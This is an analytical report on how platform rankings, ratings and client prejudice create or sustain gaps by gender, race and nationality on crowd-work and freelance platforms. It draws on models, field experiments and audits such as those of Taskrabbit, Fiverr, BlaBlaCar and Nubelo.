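If a platform asks customers for more detail, some won't bother to give it. When Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, required people to describe what was suspicious before reporting someone, the number of reports fell. Barocas said it was unclear whether the site had deterred prejudice or just made reporting tedious.

### What the ranking maximizes

Platforms usually feed ratings into a ranking and have to choose a goal for it. The Integrity Institute, a network of people who work on platform safety, gives the example of a dating site that tries to produce as many matches as possible. Its software may learn to avoid recommending people with uncommon traits, because they get fewer matches.

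Suppose two of the equally good workers from the earlier example, one from A and one from B, compete for one place in each of ten searches. Clients hire the worker from A 20% of the time they see her and the worker from B 16% of the time. Maximizing total hires again gives the worker from A all ten places, for an expected 2 hires.

Suppose the platform instead maximizes the number of workers who get at least one job. If it always shows the first worker, the expected number is 0.89. If it gives each worker five searches, the number rises to 1.25, while total hires fall from 2 to 1.8. The second worker now gets half the exposure, and the platform hasn't used data on gender or race, which it would need to have or guess to reorder a list by group.

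Platforms may also rank workers to increase their own revenue. Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman (2025), in *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?*, ran an experiment with 465,000 employers on a large job platform. They used ads to move workers with paid "premium" memberships to the top of search results. Employers gave those workers more attention but hired 0.9% fewer people overall. The experiment is stronger evidence that position itself affects attention than the Taskrabbit correlation is, because the researchers changed the order themselves.

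Paid placement favours workers who can afford it, and foreign-born freelancers in the Eurofound survey earned much less than others. But paid placement can also give unknown workers a chance. Hannane (2024), summarized in the appendices to the guarantee study, found that new and unrated freelancers paid to promote their bids while established ones did not. Paid placement can therefore narrow or widen a gap between groups, depending on which group has more newcomers and how much they can spend.

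The effect of a ranking also depends on whether clients or workers make first contact. Barocas pointed out that when clients contact workers, they may never contact some of them, while an open job post lets everyone apply. A study by Hong and colleagues (2021), also in the appendices, found that direct messages between workers and clients increased hiring, especially of lower-status workers. A platform that replaces applications with a software-written shortlist removes some of these chances to make contact.

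### How fast a worker has to be

On a first-come list, a worker who is qualified and visible can still lose a job by looking too late. For someone who checks the list at regular intervals, the chance of seeing a job is at most:

P(sees job) = minutes the job stays open / minutes between checks

If each batch of tasks lasts ten minutes, a worker who checks every ten minutes sees every batch, while a parent who can check only once an hour sees one in six. This would add to the disadvantage that mothers on Mechanical Turk already had from interruptions. If the client accepted applications for an hour and then chose among the applicants at random, both workers would have the same chance of getting the work.

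Care platforms impose similar demands. NELP reports that job openings can attract dozens of applicants in a short time, so care workers have to check their accounts constantly. They also have to respond to 75% of messages within 24 hours. Many can't afford the resources they need to keep up, and those who don't know the platforms' unspoken cultural norms are at a further disadvantage. White, US-born caregivers typically get the better-paid jobs, but response time is only one of many possible reasons.

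Speed may matter less where clients compare bids. In the guarantee study's data, later bids on a job were slightly more likely to win than earlier ones, after adjustment for price and the worker's record. This might only be because clients stop looking once they see a bid they like, so the winning bid tends to arrive near the end. Still, bidding first had no apparent advantage. A platform that pushes freelancers to reply within minutes may be excluding people for the sake of fast replies that its clients don't particularly want.

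### Tasks built around someone else's body or working day

A client on a microtask platform usually sets one time limit and one price for all workers. If a task pays $2 and takes most people 10 minutes, but takes a blind worker 15 minutes with a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud), she earns $8 an hour while others earn $12. If the time limit is 12 minutes, she can't finish the task. If the task depends on an image with no text description, she can't do it even with extra time.

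These barriers can also affect recommendations. A worker who runs out of time may complete fewer tasks, and software that learns from completions could then stop showing her similar ones, even though she could do them with more time. This effect is plausible, but its size on real platforms has to be inferred. The loss would fall on people with few alternatives. Williams and colleagues cite research by Gray and Suri on disabled crowd workers in India, some of whom had chosen this work because conventional jobs were inaccessible or employers discriminated against them.

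A platform could require clients to use accessible templates and let workers request more time. Some tasks, such as judging the colours in a photograph, can't be made accessible to everyone, but time limits are often defaults that nobody reconsidered.

Williams and colleagues argue more broadly that designers often build crowd work platforms from a "Global North" perspective, meaning around the habits of richer countries. They point out that most clients are in those countries and most workers are not. As a result, well-paid tasks can appear in the middle of the night for workers in Venezuela, some of whom stay online around the clock to catch them. In another example, from research in India, some women's crowd work earnings went to their husbands. A payment system that assumes each worker controls her own account would not prevent that.

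These examples make the claim credible, but they don't establish how much work people lose as a result. Williams and colleagues make the claim in their introduction but did not test it in their own study, a survey of 100 workers on Toloka in 16 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Respondents took pride in the work, saw it as a step towards financial independence, and resisted tools designed around gender because they valued neutrality. Designers who tried to correct for culture by guessing what these workers wanted might well have guessed wrong.

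The effect of time zones would be easier to measure than the influence of a whole culture. When well-paid tasks arrive during the night in Caracas, a platform could hold back a random half until morning there and compare who completes each half.

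## Do early gaps grow or shrink over time?

A worker who misses a batch of well-paid tasks also misses the ratings that would have come with them, and many platforms use ratings to decide which workers to show next. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's past recommendations shape the data behind its later ones. Workers who are shown more often get more jobs, and the ratings and work history from those jobs lead the platform to show them more.

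*The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* reports a field experiment in an online labour market that tested whether exposure to employers leads to jobs. Software recommended workers to some employers with technical vacancies, and those employers filled them at a 20% higher rate than a control group.

Cui (2025), in *Bidding for Reputation*, used 2.7 million bids for programming jobs on Freelancer.com to measure how reviews affect a worker's chance of winning a job. A worker's first good review raised her chance by 46%, and the first ten raised it by 158%. Even bad reviews helped a little, perhaps because the worker had still gained experience. Freelancer.com's default order for bids depends partly on ratings and past experience, so reviewed workers may also appear higher on the client's screen. Cui's figures don't separate the effect of higher placement from clients' own preference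 for reviewed workers.

### From 40% of the exposure to 7%

In the earlier example, prejudiced clients hire the 300 good workers in group A 20% of the time they see them and the 200 equally good workers in group B 16% of the time. Suppose the platform starts by giving B 40% of the exposure, which matches its share of the good workers. Out of 1,000 views, A gets 600 views and 120 hires, while B gets 400 views and 64 hires. The platform then divides the next 1,000 views in proportion to those hires, so B's share drops to 64/184, or 35%. The ratio between the groups shrinks by the same factor every round:

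B's views / A's views after n rounds = (40/60) × 0.8ⁿ

B's share falls to 18% after five rounds and 7% after ten, although clients are no more prejudiced than they were at the start. If clients treated the groups equally, B's share would stay where it began. That would be fine at 40%, but a group that began at 20% because of an earlier mistake would stay at 20% indefinitely.

How fast the share falls depends on how the platform turns hires into exposure.

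| What determines exposure | B's share after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires in the last round | 35% | 18% | 7% |
| All hires so far, starting from 120 for A and 80 for B | 38% | 33% | 30% |
| Each worker's hires per view | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Hires in the last round, while clients' prejudice halves every round | 35% | 31% | 30% |

If the platform counts hires per view, the whole group's share stops falling after one round, because workers no longer lose credit for jobs whose clients never saw them. Counting all past hires slows the fall, while counting only recent ones, as with Taskrabbit's 30-day window, speeds it up.

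In the last row, prejudice has almost disappeared by the tenth round, but B's share remains at 30%. The platform still treats the hires B lost to prejudice as a sign that clients want B's workers less.

Several of these assumptions don't hold on real platforms. Popular workers in A get fully booked, so the software has to show someone else. One worker's gain may also take less work from others than the example assumes, because the recommendation experiment found no evidence that recommended workers displaced other candidates. Some platforms also show newcomers regardless of their history, as Upwork says it does to some extent.

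Other changes to the example would hurt B more. Workers who get few jobs may leave the platform. A platform that sorts by score, instead of giving exposure in proportion to it, could push B off the first page in a single round. The calculation therefore shows how the effects of a constant prejudice can compound, but it can't be used to predict how far the gap will grow on any real platform.

### When some employers doubt new minority workers

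The example holds clients' prejudice fixed, but prejudice that comes from a false belief should weaken as evidence builds up. Monachou and Ashlagi model this in *Discrimination in Online Markets* (2019). Minority and majority workers in their model are equally skilled, and reviews are equally fair to both. Some employers, however, wrongly believe that a minority worker without reviews is less likely to be skilled. All employers update their beliefs with a simple formula:

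estimated chance that a worker is skilled = (good reviews + G₀) / (all reviews + N₀)

G₀ and N₀ are imaginary reviews that represent what an employer believed beforehand. Suppose most employers treat every newcomer as if she had ten reviews, five of them good, but the doubting employers treat a minority worker as if only three of the ten were good.

| Real reviews of a minority worker | Most employers' estimate | Doubting employers' estimate |
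|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% |
| 10, of which 8 are good | 65% | 55% |
| 90, of which 72 are good | 77% | 75% |

Reviews gradually outweigh the false belief, and Monachou and Ashlagi prove that both kinds of employer reach the same estimate if a worker stays long enough. Minority workers still earn less over their careers than equally skilled majority workers, because later equal treatment doesn't make up for the jobs they lost early on.

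Employers can also stop learning about a worker's ability. If their estimate of it is so low that none of them will hire her, she can't get better reviews to raise it, so a few bad early reviews can end her career on the platform. A minority worker starts closer to that point with the employers who doubt her ability.

The model is optimistic in that it ignores how a worker's record affects her exposure to employers. In the model, the platform pairs every worker with one random employer per period, however few reviews she has. On a platform that ranks workers by their records, a minority worker would face the same doubts and also meet fewer employers, so the gap would probably take longer to close.

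Monachou and Ashlagi also propose a remedy. The platform could use past rejections to identify employers who doubt minority workers, then match minority workers with other employers as far as the numbers of workers and employers allow. In the model, this helps minority workers without hurting majority workers, but the result doesn't cover the effect on employers. They suggest that similar reasoning may explain why platforms often boost new workers to the top of search results.

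### When a good rating goes stale

A gap can also appear when no client is prejudiced and both groups have the same skills. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2020) models a gap that arises because workers' quality changes over time, so their ratings go out of date. In the model, clients see a worker's group and whether the worker's current rating is good or bad, but not when anyone last checked it.

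Suppose clients start to prefer well-rated workers from group A, for whatever reason. Those workers get more jobs, and each job gives a client a chance to notice that a worker has got worse and lower the rating. Good ratings therefore become more reliable in group A than in group B. Clients who notice this now have a sound reason to choose workers from group A, so the preference sustains itself.

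The paper gives a formula for how reliable a good rating is. If c is the number of accurate checks that a worker gets, on average, in the time it takes for quality to change, then:

share of good-rated workers who really are good = 1 − 1 / (2 + c)

Groups A and B have the same number of good workers, and the rating system applies the same rule to everyone. If workers in A get eight checks and workers in B get two in the same period, 90% of the workers rated good in A are actually good, compared with 75% in B.

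For workers with bad ratings, the gap closes instead. Only 10% of bad-rated workers are actually good after eight checks, compared with 25% after two. Bad-rated workers in the neglected group, who get fewer checks, are therefore more likely to be good, so clients move towards them. Che and colleagues compare this pattern to a glass ceiling because it holds back only the workers with good ratings.

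Competition between clients limits the effect. When too many clients want the same workers in group A, each has more trouble hiring one, and some return to group B. Che and colleagues find that discrimination can last only when this crowding is weak enough, and only for a middle range of client numbers and rating quality. Within part of that range, equal treatment is unstable, so a small shift in clients' attention can tip the market towards one group. Raising the quality of a platform's ratings from a low level can therefore create a gap, then remove it once the quality is very high.

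*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, calls this situation a "learning trap", in which people in the market learn too little about one group to correct their view of it. It is less clear how many real clients fall into it. To do so, they would have to work out that one group's ratings are older than another's, and a platform that shows the date of each review lets them check directly.

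### When the ratings themselves are biased

Both of those models assume honest ratings. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, drop that assumption and examine what a platform can do about biased ratings. Their study is a computer simulation of 40 workers, 20 from a dominant group and 20 from a marginalised one.

Each time a simulated client needs someone, the platform shows a list of workers, with some places reserved for those with a good rating. The client picks a worker at random, with a lower chance of picking someone with a bad rating, and can't see which group a worker belongs to when choosing. The worker then either makes an effort or doesn't. A job pays 1.2 units and effort costs 1, so workers are tempted to do the job badly.

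The client rates the work as good or bad, and the new rating replaces the old one. The bias is that clients sometimes give marginalised workers a bad rating for good work. If they do this 15% of the time, a hard-working marginalised worker has a good rating only 85% of the time, while a hard-working worker from the dominant group always has one. Workers tend to copy members of their own group who are doing better, so hard work spreads within a group if it leaves workers better off.

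In one version, clients saw ten workers and misjudged 30% of the marginalised group's good work. When the platform reserved five of the ten places for workers with good ratings, most dominant workers made an effort and most marginalised workers did not. When it reserved all ten, both groups made an effort. Smit and Santos suggest that effort was not worthwhile for marginalised workers in the first case because they found it hard to keep a good rating and gained too little from having one. Biased ratings can therefore create a real difference in quality between groups that had the same abilities and costs, and a platform that looked only at its records would conclude that the ratings were accurate.

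Smit and Santos judged each design by clients' experience and fairness. They measured clients' experience as the share of workers who made an effort. They measured fairness as the ratio of the worse-off group's average income to the better-off group's, after subtracting the cost of effort from both.

In the first case, the platform had to treat all workers alike. With 20 places on the list and 15% bias, reserving more places for workers with good ratings always improved clients' experience, but it improved fairness only up to a point. Once both groups were working hard, reserving still more places mainly removed marginalised workers who hadn't deserved their bad ratings. The platform then had to choose between better service for clients and fairer incomes for workers.

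The choice largely disappeared when the platform could also guarantee some of the places to marginalised workers with good ratings. Fairness was highest with three of the 20 places guaranteed when bias was 15%, and with nine guaranteed when bias was 50%. Clients noticed almost no difference, because the platform was replacing one hard-working person with another. The exception was when bias was low and the guarantee very large, because dominant workers then got so little benefit from a good rating that some stopped making an effort.

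Fairness fell sharply when a platform guaranteed more or fewer places than the best number, and that number was easy to miss. But even when the platform knew only that the bias lay within a wide range, planning for the worst case gave fairer results than guaranteeing no places.

The numbers three and nine are specific to the simulation and don't show how many places a real platform should guarantee. The simulated workers never join or leave, and because each rating replaces the last, nobody builds up a long history. This is why the income gap settles at a steady level, while in the shrinking-share example it keeps growing. On a platform that shows names and photos, clients could also pass over the workers in the guaranteed places, a problem that experiments with real hiring choices have examined.

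### Jobs that reveal successes and jobs that reveal failures

Whether a small early gap grows may also depend on the kind of work. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) compares jobs where employers learn mainly from rare successes, such as high-stakes sales, with jobs where they learn mainly from rare failures, such as flying a plane. In both cases, an employer choosing between two workers believes that worker A is very slightly more likely to be good.

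Where successes matter, the employer tries A first. If no success comes, her opinion of A falls until it matches her opinion of B, and from then on she treats them equally. The smaller the initial difference, the sooner this happens.

When an employer judges workers by their failures, every day without one makes the employer more confident in A, so B gets a chance only if A fails. Suppose each worker has about a 50% chance of being good and a bad worker fails almost immediately. A keeps the job half the time. B keeps it only when A is bad and B is good, which happens a quarter of the time. An initial difference of almost zero therefore leaves B with half of A's expected earnings. Bardhi and colleagues find that the gap between groups widens when jobs are scarce, and that letting workers accept lower wages doesn't remove it.

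Platforms where nearly everyone has five stars look more like the second case, where only failures are informative, because one more good rating reveals little about a worker. About 80% of the ratings in Cui's Freelancer.com sample were five stars. But good reviews still greatly improved workers' chances, so Freelancer.com fits this case only partly.

Hiring from every group at first can help when one group would otherwise never get a chance. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) supports this in a model where people favour candidates from their own group and each person hired has a say in later hiring. Choosing from each group in turn until there was enough evidence to compare them did nearly as well as the best possible policy, even though the employer didn't know how strong the bias was.

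### Where reviews closed the gap

The best evidence that gaps can shrink comes from BlaBlaCar, a French platform where drivers sell spare seats on long car journeys. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) found that new ethnic-minority drivers earned 11.6% less than similar non-minority drivers. The gap narrowed as drivers collected reviews, and after about 20 reviews it was small and no longer statistically significant.

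Drivers who reach 20 reviews might differ from those who give up earlier, so this pattern alone doesn't show that reviews closed the gap. A 2018 rail strike provided a better test. Booking requests rose sixfold on strike days, and drivers who happened to be on the road got more passengers and so more reviews. They earned more after the strike than other drivers, and the benefit was 61% larger for minority drivers.

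Using a statistical model, Lambin and Palikot then estimated that passengers expected new minority drivers to deliver a ride worth 3.06 out of 5. After the trip, passengers gave these drivers an average of 4.92. This is the kind of false belief in Monachou and Ashlagi's model, and here too catching up was expensive. New minority drivers set their prices an estimated 7.2% below the level that would have earned them the most in the short run, compared with 4.7% for other new drivers, and also put in more effort. Starting out as a minority driver reduced expected profit by about €33, and roughly half of that loss would have disappeared if passengers had held correct beliefs from the start.

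The same model suggests that more informative ratings would narrow the gap by about a fifth, while vaguer ones would widen it. On BlaBlaCar, the main problem was what passengers believed before they had seen any ratings, and better information corrects those beliefs faster. On the home-services platform, the problem was bias in the ratings themselves, so switching from five stars to thumbs closed a racial pay gap because the coarser scale left less room for bias.

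BlaBlaCar also lists rides by departure time, not by drivers' reviews, so a poor start doesn't push a driver down the page. Newcomers don't have this protection on a freelance platform that ranks workers by their history. BlaBlaCar drivers are also amateurs sharing the cost of a trip they were making anyway, so a slow start matters less to them than to someone who needs the income.

The Airbnb field experiments mentioned earlier provide similar evidence. Hosts were 19 percentage points less likely to accept guests with African-American-sounding names, but according to Lambin and Palikot's summary, a single positive review made the gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. A brief by the researchers, published by the Cato Institute, adds that even a blank review reduced discrimination, whereas guests' own descriptions of themselves did not. The evidence that helped came from someone else,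 and a new worker can't produce that alone.

### What a first job is worth

In an experiment reported in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave each a public evaluation, either brief or detailed. Being hired substantially improved their later employment, and detailed evaluations helped more than brief ones. Because she chose the workers at random, the benefit can't be explained by better workers having been hired first.

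Clients have little reason to try out newcomers. A client who hires one takes the risk, but if her review is public, every later client can use what she learned. Pallais argues that clients therefore hire too few inexperienced workers unless the workers can compensate them. Cui estimates that for a typical worker on Freelancer.com, 35% of the value of a first review goes to the worker and 65% to the clients who might hire her in future.

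Newcomers can partly compensate by charging less. On Freelancer.com, they start with low bids and raise them by about 5% after the first good review and 17% after the first ten. But some may be reluctant to bid low. In a survey of 481 new freelancers from 37 low- and middle-income countries, described on a World Bank blog, 44% thought bidding below the client's budget would make their work look poor.

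The platform could instead subsidize the hiring of workers without reviews. In Cui's model, a 30% subsidy would produce the largest total benefit to workers, clients and the platform. A 20% subsidy would be the most profitable for the platform and would still deliver 80% of that gain. A subsidy wouldn't require data on race or gender, and it would most help whichever group had the most workers without reviews. However, it wouldn't help experienced workers whose reviews were biased.

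## What have studies of crowd work platforms found?

Much of the evidence on whether early gaps last comes from models and from a ride-sharing site. The most detailed outside measurements of who gets exposure on crowd work platforms are eleven years old. Other studies measure later outcomes, such as who gets hired and how much they earn, but biased recommendations are only one possible cause of differences in hiring and earnings.

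### Reviews and ratings on Taskrabbit and Fiverr

Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, examined about 13,500 worker profiles that they copied from Taskrabbit and Fiverr in November and December 2015. The 3,707 Taskrabbit profiles covered every worker the site listed in 30 US cities. The other 9,788 came from nine randomly chosen types of work on Fiverr, where people sell online services such as translation and logo design. The researchers also searched both sites as a client would and recorded the order of the results.

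Neither site published workers' gender or race, so the researchers had each profile photo reviewed by two people on Mechanical Turk, who classified the worker as male or female, and as white, Black or Asian. The two reviewers agreed on 88% of the Taskrabbit photos and 85% of the Fiverr ones. These labels may differ from how workers describe themselves, but clients also form their impressions from the photos. On Fiverr, 56% of workers had no label, many because they had no photo or used a picture that didn't show a person.

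The researchers then used regressions to compare workers with similar records, such as time on the site. The numbers in brackets are regression coefficients, and a negative one means lower ratings.

| Comparison | Taskrabbit | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Women's reviews, against men's | 8% fewer | No clear difference |
| Black workers' reviews, against white workers' | No clear difference | 38% fewer |
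| Women's ratings, against men's | No clear difference | Higher (0.18) |
| Black workers' ratings, against white workers' | Lower (−0.31) | Lower (−0.45) |
| Asian workers' ratings, against white workers' | No clear difference | Lower (−0.22) |

In their conclusion, Hannák and colleagues write that Asian workers got higher ratings on Fiverr, but their regression has the opposite result.

Black workers on Taskrabbit had an average rating of 0.97 out of 1, and white workers averaged 0.98. Taskrabbit used thumbs up or down, so this small gap fits the home-services study, in which a two-point scale shrank the racial gap in ratings without removing it.

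On Fiverr, Black workers had an average rating of 3.0 out of 5, and white workers 3.3. But workers with no picture had a median rating of 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so these averages apparently count unrated workers as zeros. Part of the gap may therefore exist because fewer Black workers had ratings, rather than because clients rated their work lower.

Women on Taskrabbit had an average of 33 reviews, compared with 59 for men. Most of that gap disappears among workers with the same number of completed tasks and similar activity. But if the platform had shown women to fewer clients, they would have completed fewer tasks, and this comparison would hide the effect of that lower visibility.

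On Fiverr, workers whose picture didn't show a person got slightly more reviews than similar workers, while those with no picture got fewer. Clients may have been put off more by a missing picture than by not knowing what a worker looked like, although people who never upload a picture may also be less serious about finding work.

### A ranking gap that changed from city to city

Hannák and colleagues searched Taskrabbit in its ten largest cities and found that workers' rank differed by perceived race and gender, even among those with similar ratings and experience. The table compares each group with white men. The last column shows the chance, calculated from the coefficients, of appearing in the top half of a list where a similar white man would have a 50% chance. This calculation assumes the regression has the usual logistic form.

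| Perceived group | Coefficient | Chance of being in the top half |
|---|---|---|
| White women | −0.47 | 39% |
| Black men | −0.43 | 39% |
| Asian women | +0.09 | 52% |
| Asian men | +0.19 | 55% |
| Black women | +0.40 | 60% |

Black women ranked highest, although separate prejudices against women and Black people should have put them last. The regression doesn't adjust for city, so part of this pattern could come from differences in where each group worked. The same workers also appear in many lists, so the 9,132 search results behind the table represent far fewer people.

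Hannák and colleagues called the results "somewhat confusing" and ran separate regressions for four of the largest cities. The coefficient for women was −1.46 in New York, 0.02 in Los Angeles, 0.52 in Chicago and 0.90 in San Francisco. Women's position clearly differed between cities, but it is uncertain which cities favoured them, because the coefficients for other factors, such as length of membership, also have the opposite sign from those in the combined results. A regression for gender alone across the combined cities showed no significant difference between men and women, so an auditor who relied on that result could have passed a system that treated women very differently in New York and San Francisco.

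The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that the ranking algorithm caused these gaps by responding to clients' behaviour. They found no sign that Taskrabbit intended the gaps. Since the regression adjusts for average ratings and the number of reviews, the cause would have to be something else, such as clicks on profiles or extra weight on negative feedback. Workers' own choices about price and availability could also contribute, because Taskrabbit now lists both among its ranking factors and the regression adjusts for neither.

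On Fiverr, the researchers found no link between rank and perceived gender or race. They tried to predict both a worker's average position and whether the worker appeared in the top 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of results. None of the factors they recorded predicted rank, not even ratings, although Fiverr said it sorted by ratings by default. These results are only weak evidence against bias, because more than half of the Fiverr workers had no gender or race label.

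Hannák and colleagues write that they can't tell from their data why feedback differs between groups or how much the difference affects hiring. They also didn't know where clients lived, so a preference for nearby workers could look like a racial preference in a segregated city. They describe the work as a case study of two services at one point in time, and both sites may have changed their algorithms in the eleven years since.

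### How the study came to support claims about task recommendations

Williams and colleagues cite this study for the claim that biased datasets and design standards can contribute to biased job recommendations on crowdsourcing platforms. They also cite it, along with other work, for the claims that women often get different task recommendations than men do and that algorithms assign women fewer tasks.

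Hannák and colleagues recorded the order in which a platform showed workers to clients, and had no data on which jobs it showed or assigned to workers. They left out microtask platforms because clients there care little about who does a task that often costs less than a dollar. Williams and colleagues were writing about Toloka, a microtask platform.

Biased training data and design standards could still produce biased job recommendations. The Taskrabbit results make this more plausible because they show unequal feedback and unequal rankings on the same platform. But the study can't support the stronger claims that women get different recommendations and fewer tasks. Ranking women lower in clients' searches may reduce the work they get, but it doesn't show whether the platform would also recommend worse jobs to them.

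In their own survey, Williams and colleagues asked 100 Toloka workers, half of them women, whether gender affected the outcomes of crowd work, but the answers don't fill the gap. The average answer was 2.1 on a five-point scale, which the researchers read as disagreement. One worker said that a man or a woman could do the same job.

But workers can't easily notice this kind of bias. Each sees only her own task list, so a man and a woman could get different tasks for years without either finding out. Workers who felt mistreated may also have left before the survey. Williams and colleagues conclude that workers may have trouble seeing the effects of gender, and call for audits of the platforms.

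### Pay gaps between men and women

Pay is easier to measure than recommendations, and several studies have found that women on these platforms earn less per hour than men. Adams-Prassl and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk, as did Litman, Robinson and colleagues in *The persistence of pay inequality* (2020). ASU Now's *ASU research finds that women earn 18 percent less than men* (2018) describes a study of Freelancer.com, and *Women in gig economy work less in the evenings* (2022) reports Foong and colleagues' results for Upwork.

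| Platform | Data | Women's hourly pay or rates, against men's |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, workers with a pay-tracking plug-in | 1,805 workers, 1.6 million tasks, 2015–17 | 20% lower |
| Mechanical Turk, research tasks | 22,271 workers, nearly 5 million tasks, 2016–17 | 10.5% lower |
| Freelancer.com, IT, software and website jobs | One year of data, reported in 2018 | 19% lower |
| Upwork | Median hourly rates, reported in 2022 | 26% lower |

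The Mechanical Turk gaps are the most useful for testing explanations. Workers there chose tasks from an open list and were anonymous to clients, so neither a personalised recommender nor clients' prejudice is a likely cause. Litman and colleagues also excluded tasks open to only one gender. Filters such as approval thresholds could still have kept some women out of better-paid tasks, but a client who set one didn't know whom it excluded.

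Adams-Prassl and colleagues calculated hourly pay from the time a worker had each task open:

hourly pay = payment for the task / time between accepting and submitting it

The average task took two minutes, so small delays mattered. If a task pays $0.20, someone who finishes it in two minutes earns $6 an hour, while someone who needs 30 seconds more earns $4.80, or 20% less.

The women in this study interrupted their work more often, and the site's design meant that interruptions reduced their earnings. When a worker submitted one task from a large batch, the site immediately opened the next, and both men and women worked faster when they did many in a row. Parents who kept stopping lost that advantage. The researchers found no significant pay gap among workers without children.

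Litman and colleagues also inferred that speed explained much of the gap, but they found a second cause. Women chose tasks with advertised hourly pay 5.8% lower than the tasks men chose. This difference appeared at every hour of the day, at every level of experience, and among workers with and without children. It also remained after the researchers adjusted for how quickly workers accepted tasks, so men getting to the best tasks first doesn't fully explain it. The researchers could not explain why women chose lower-paying tasks.

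Adams-Prassl and colleagues, by contrast, found no gender difference in task selection. The two results may be compatible, because Litman and colleagues' study had about twelve times as many workers and could detect a difference that a smaller study would miss. It also covered only tasks posted through a service for researchers, while the plug-in recorded other kinds of work too.

Unequal pay does not by itself prove that a recommender is biased. Women can earn 10% to 20% less even on a site with an open task list and hidden identities, so a gap of that size on another platform could have the same causes.

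The gap on Freelancer.com is harder to interpret. Researchers attributed it mainly to the jobs women chose to seek, but the platform could still have contributed, because people can choose only from the jobs they see. Suppose a site shows men jobs that pay an average of $50 an hour and women jobs that pay an average of $40, and everybody applies at random. The records would show women choosing lower-paid work, even though the site caused the difference. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know which jobs each person saw as well as which ones they applied for.

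On Upwork, experience, education and type of work didn't fully explain the difference between women's and men's rates. Freelancers set their own rates, so the first thing to examine is what women ask for. That may depend on what clients have been willing to pay them, or on how much competition they face in the searches where they appear. Lower rates didn't always mean lower incomes, because women in some fields earned more overall by working longer hours.

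### Latin American bidders and Spanish clients

The evidence that clients' choices matter is stronger for nationality. *Geographical Discrimination in Digital Labor Platforms* (Galperin and Greppi, 2017) used records from Nubelo, a Spanish-language freelance platform, from March 2012 to December 2015. Workers in Spain made up 37% of the total but won 65% of the contracts from Spanish clients.

Galperin and Greppi then compared 46,799 bids on 2,500 jobs that had attracted both Spanish and foreign bidders. After they adjusted for price, timing, experience, feedback and past work with the client, foreign bidders were 2.2 percentage points less likely to win. The average bid had a 5.3% chance of winning, so this is a relative penalty of about 42%. The JustJobs Network figure mentioned earlier is probably the same result. Williams and colleagues also repeat it but wrongly attribute it to the platform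 Freelancer.

When Spanish clients hired a Spanish worker, they also paid a premium of about 16%, because the foreign bids they turned down were on average 14% lower.

Galperin and Greppi attribute most of the penalty to stereotypes that clients rely on when they know little about a worker. Two results support this. The premium for Spanish workers was larger on jobs where none of the bidders had a previous contract, and about three times as large where bidders had below-average feedback as where they had above-average feedback. Clients seem to have treated a poor rating as confirming what they already believed about foreign workers.

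The penalty fell from 2.8 points to 2.2 when the researchers adjusted for feedback, and they also take this drop as evidence of stereotyping. But the drop could have happened simply because fewer foreign bidders had good feedback.

Other explanations for the penalty are less convincing. Language and time differences between Spain and Latin America are small or manageable, and the results barely changed after adjusting for when each bid arrived. Clients could see little about bidders that the researchers couldn't, because Nubelo discouraged the two sides from talking before a hire. Nubelo's software affected the order in which clients saw candidates, and the study doesn't adjust for position. But the software favoured people without previous contracts, so if it affected foreign workers at all, it probably helped them.

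The penalty could still become an algorithmic one later, if a platform trained a ranking model on these hires.

### Clients who preferred women

Chan and Wang (2018), in *Hiring Preferences in Online Labor Markets*, found that clients on an online labour platform were more likely to hire women, the group that bias usually disadvantages, than comparable men. According to a summary by HKUST (2019), the Hong Kong university where Wang works, the data covered 264,875 job postings and more than 5.7 million applicants in 2012 and 2013. The researchers used software to infer gender from names and photos. The summary doesn't give the size of women's advantage, so it can't be compared with the Nubelo penalty.

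The advantage was larger with female clients, for workers from developing countries, and in jobs that people associate with women, such as administrative support. It was smaller with clients who had more experience hiring online.

Chan and Wang attribute women's hiring advantage to stereotypes about trust. Clients can judge competence from ratings, but they have to guess whether a stranger will be honest and cooperative, and they tend to expect women to be more so. In smaller tests, perceived trustworthiness, cooperativeness and attractiveness influenced hiring more than knowledge or professionalism did.

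*Hiring Biases in Online Labor Markets* (Chan and Wang, 2014), an earlier version of the study, also found that clients preferred men in male-dominated jobs. The later results don't include this preference, so it is safer not to rely on that finding.

Client choice most likely explains women's hiring advantage, because the researchers compared men and women with similar characteristics. The platform's ranking could also have contributed if it placed women higher. Whatever its cause, the advantage can have a drawback, because a recommender trained on these hires could steer women towards administrative jobs.

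Women can therefore have an advantage in hiring and still earn less per hour. The studies don't conflict, because they measure different things on different platforms. The University of Oxford's *Algorithmic or human bias*, an outline of a lecture, argues that human bias in gig hiring has had less attention than algorithmic bias. The Nubelo and hiring studies partly support that view, because clients' choices explain their results better than software does.

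### The audit that is missing

None of these studies is a direct audit of the jobs a crowd work platform recommends to its workers. Such audits are scarce, and Williams and colleagues were still calling for audits of these platforms in 2025. Companies could run audits of recommendations on data they already hold, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

The data are also old. The 2025 journal article by Adams-Prassl and colleagues uses data that end in 2017, and the Nubelo data and the Chan and Wang data are older still. All of these data predate the use of tools such as Upwork's Uma to write shortlists.

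Personalised job lists are hard to study partly because only the logged-in worker can see them. Hannák and colleagues could copy search results because anyone could see them, but an outside auditor of job lists would need workers to share what they see. This seems feasible, since 2,683 people used the Mechanical Turk plug-in to record the tasks they did. A similar tool could record the position and pay of every job a platform showed a worker, including jobs the worker ignored.

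Such a tool would show whether men and women get different jobs, but not why. A recommender that uses past applications will show different jobs to people who have applied for different jobs. To find out why the results differ, the auditor would have to compare workers with similar skills, histories and hours, or create pairs of test accounts that behave identically and differ only in gender. Test accounts may break a platform's rules or fail its identity checks.

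Pairs that differ only in gender would also miss the effect of proxies such as working hours, so the auditor would need to vary those too.

Even the Taskrabbit method of copying public results pages would now miss the shortlists that software writes for individual clients. An auditor would also need clients to share those shortlists.

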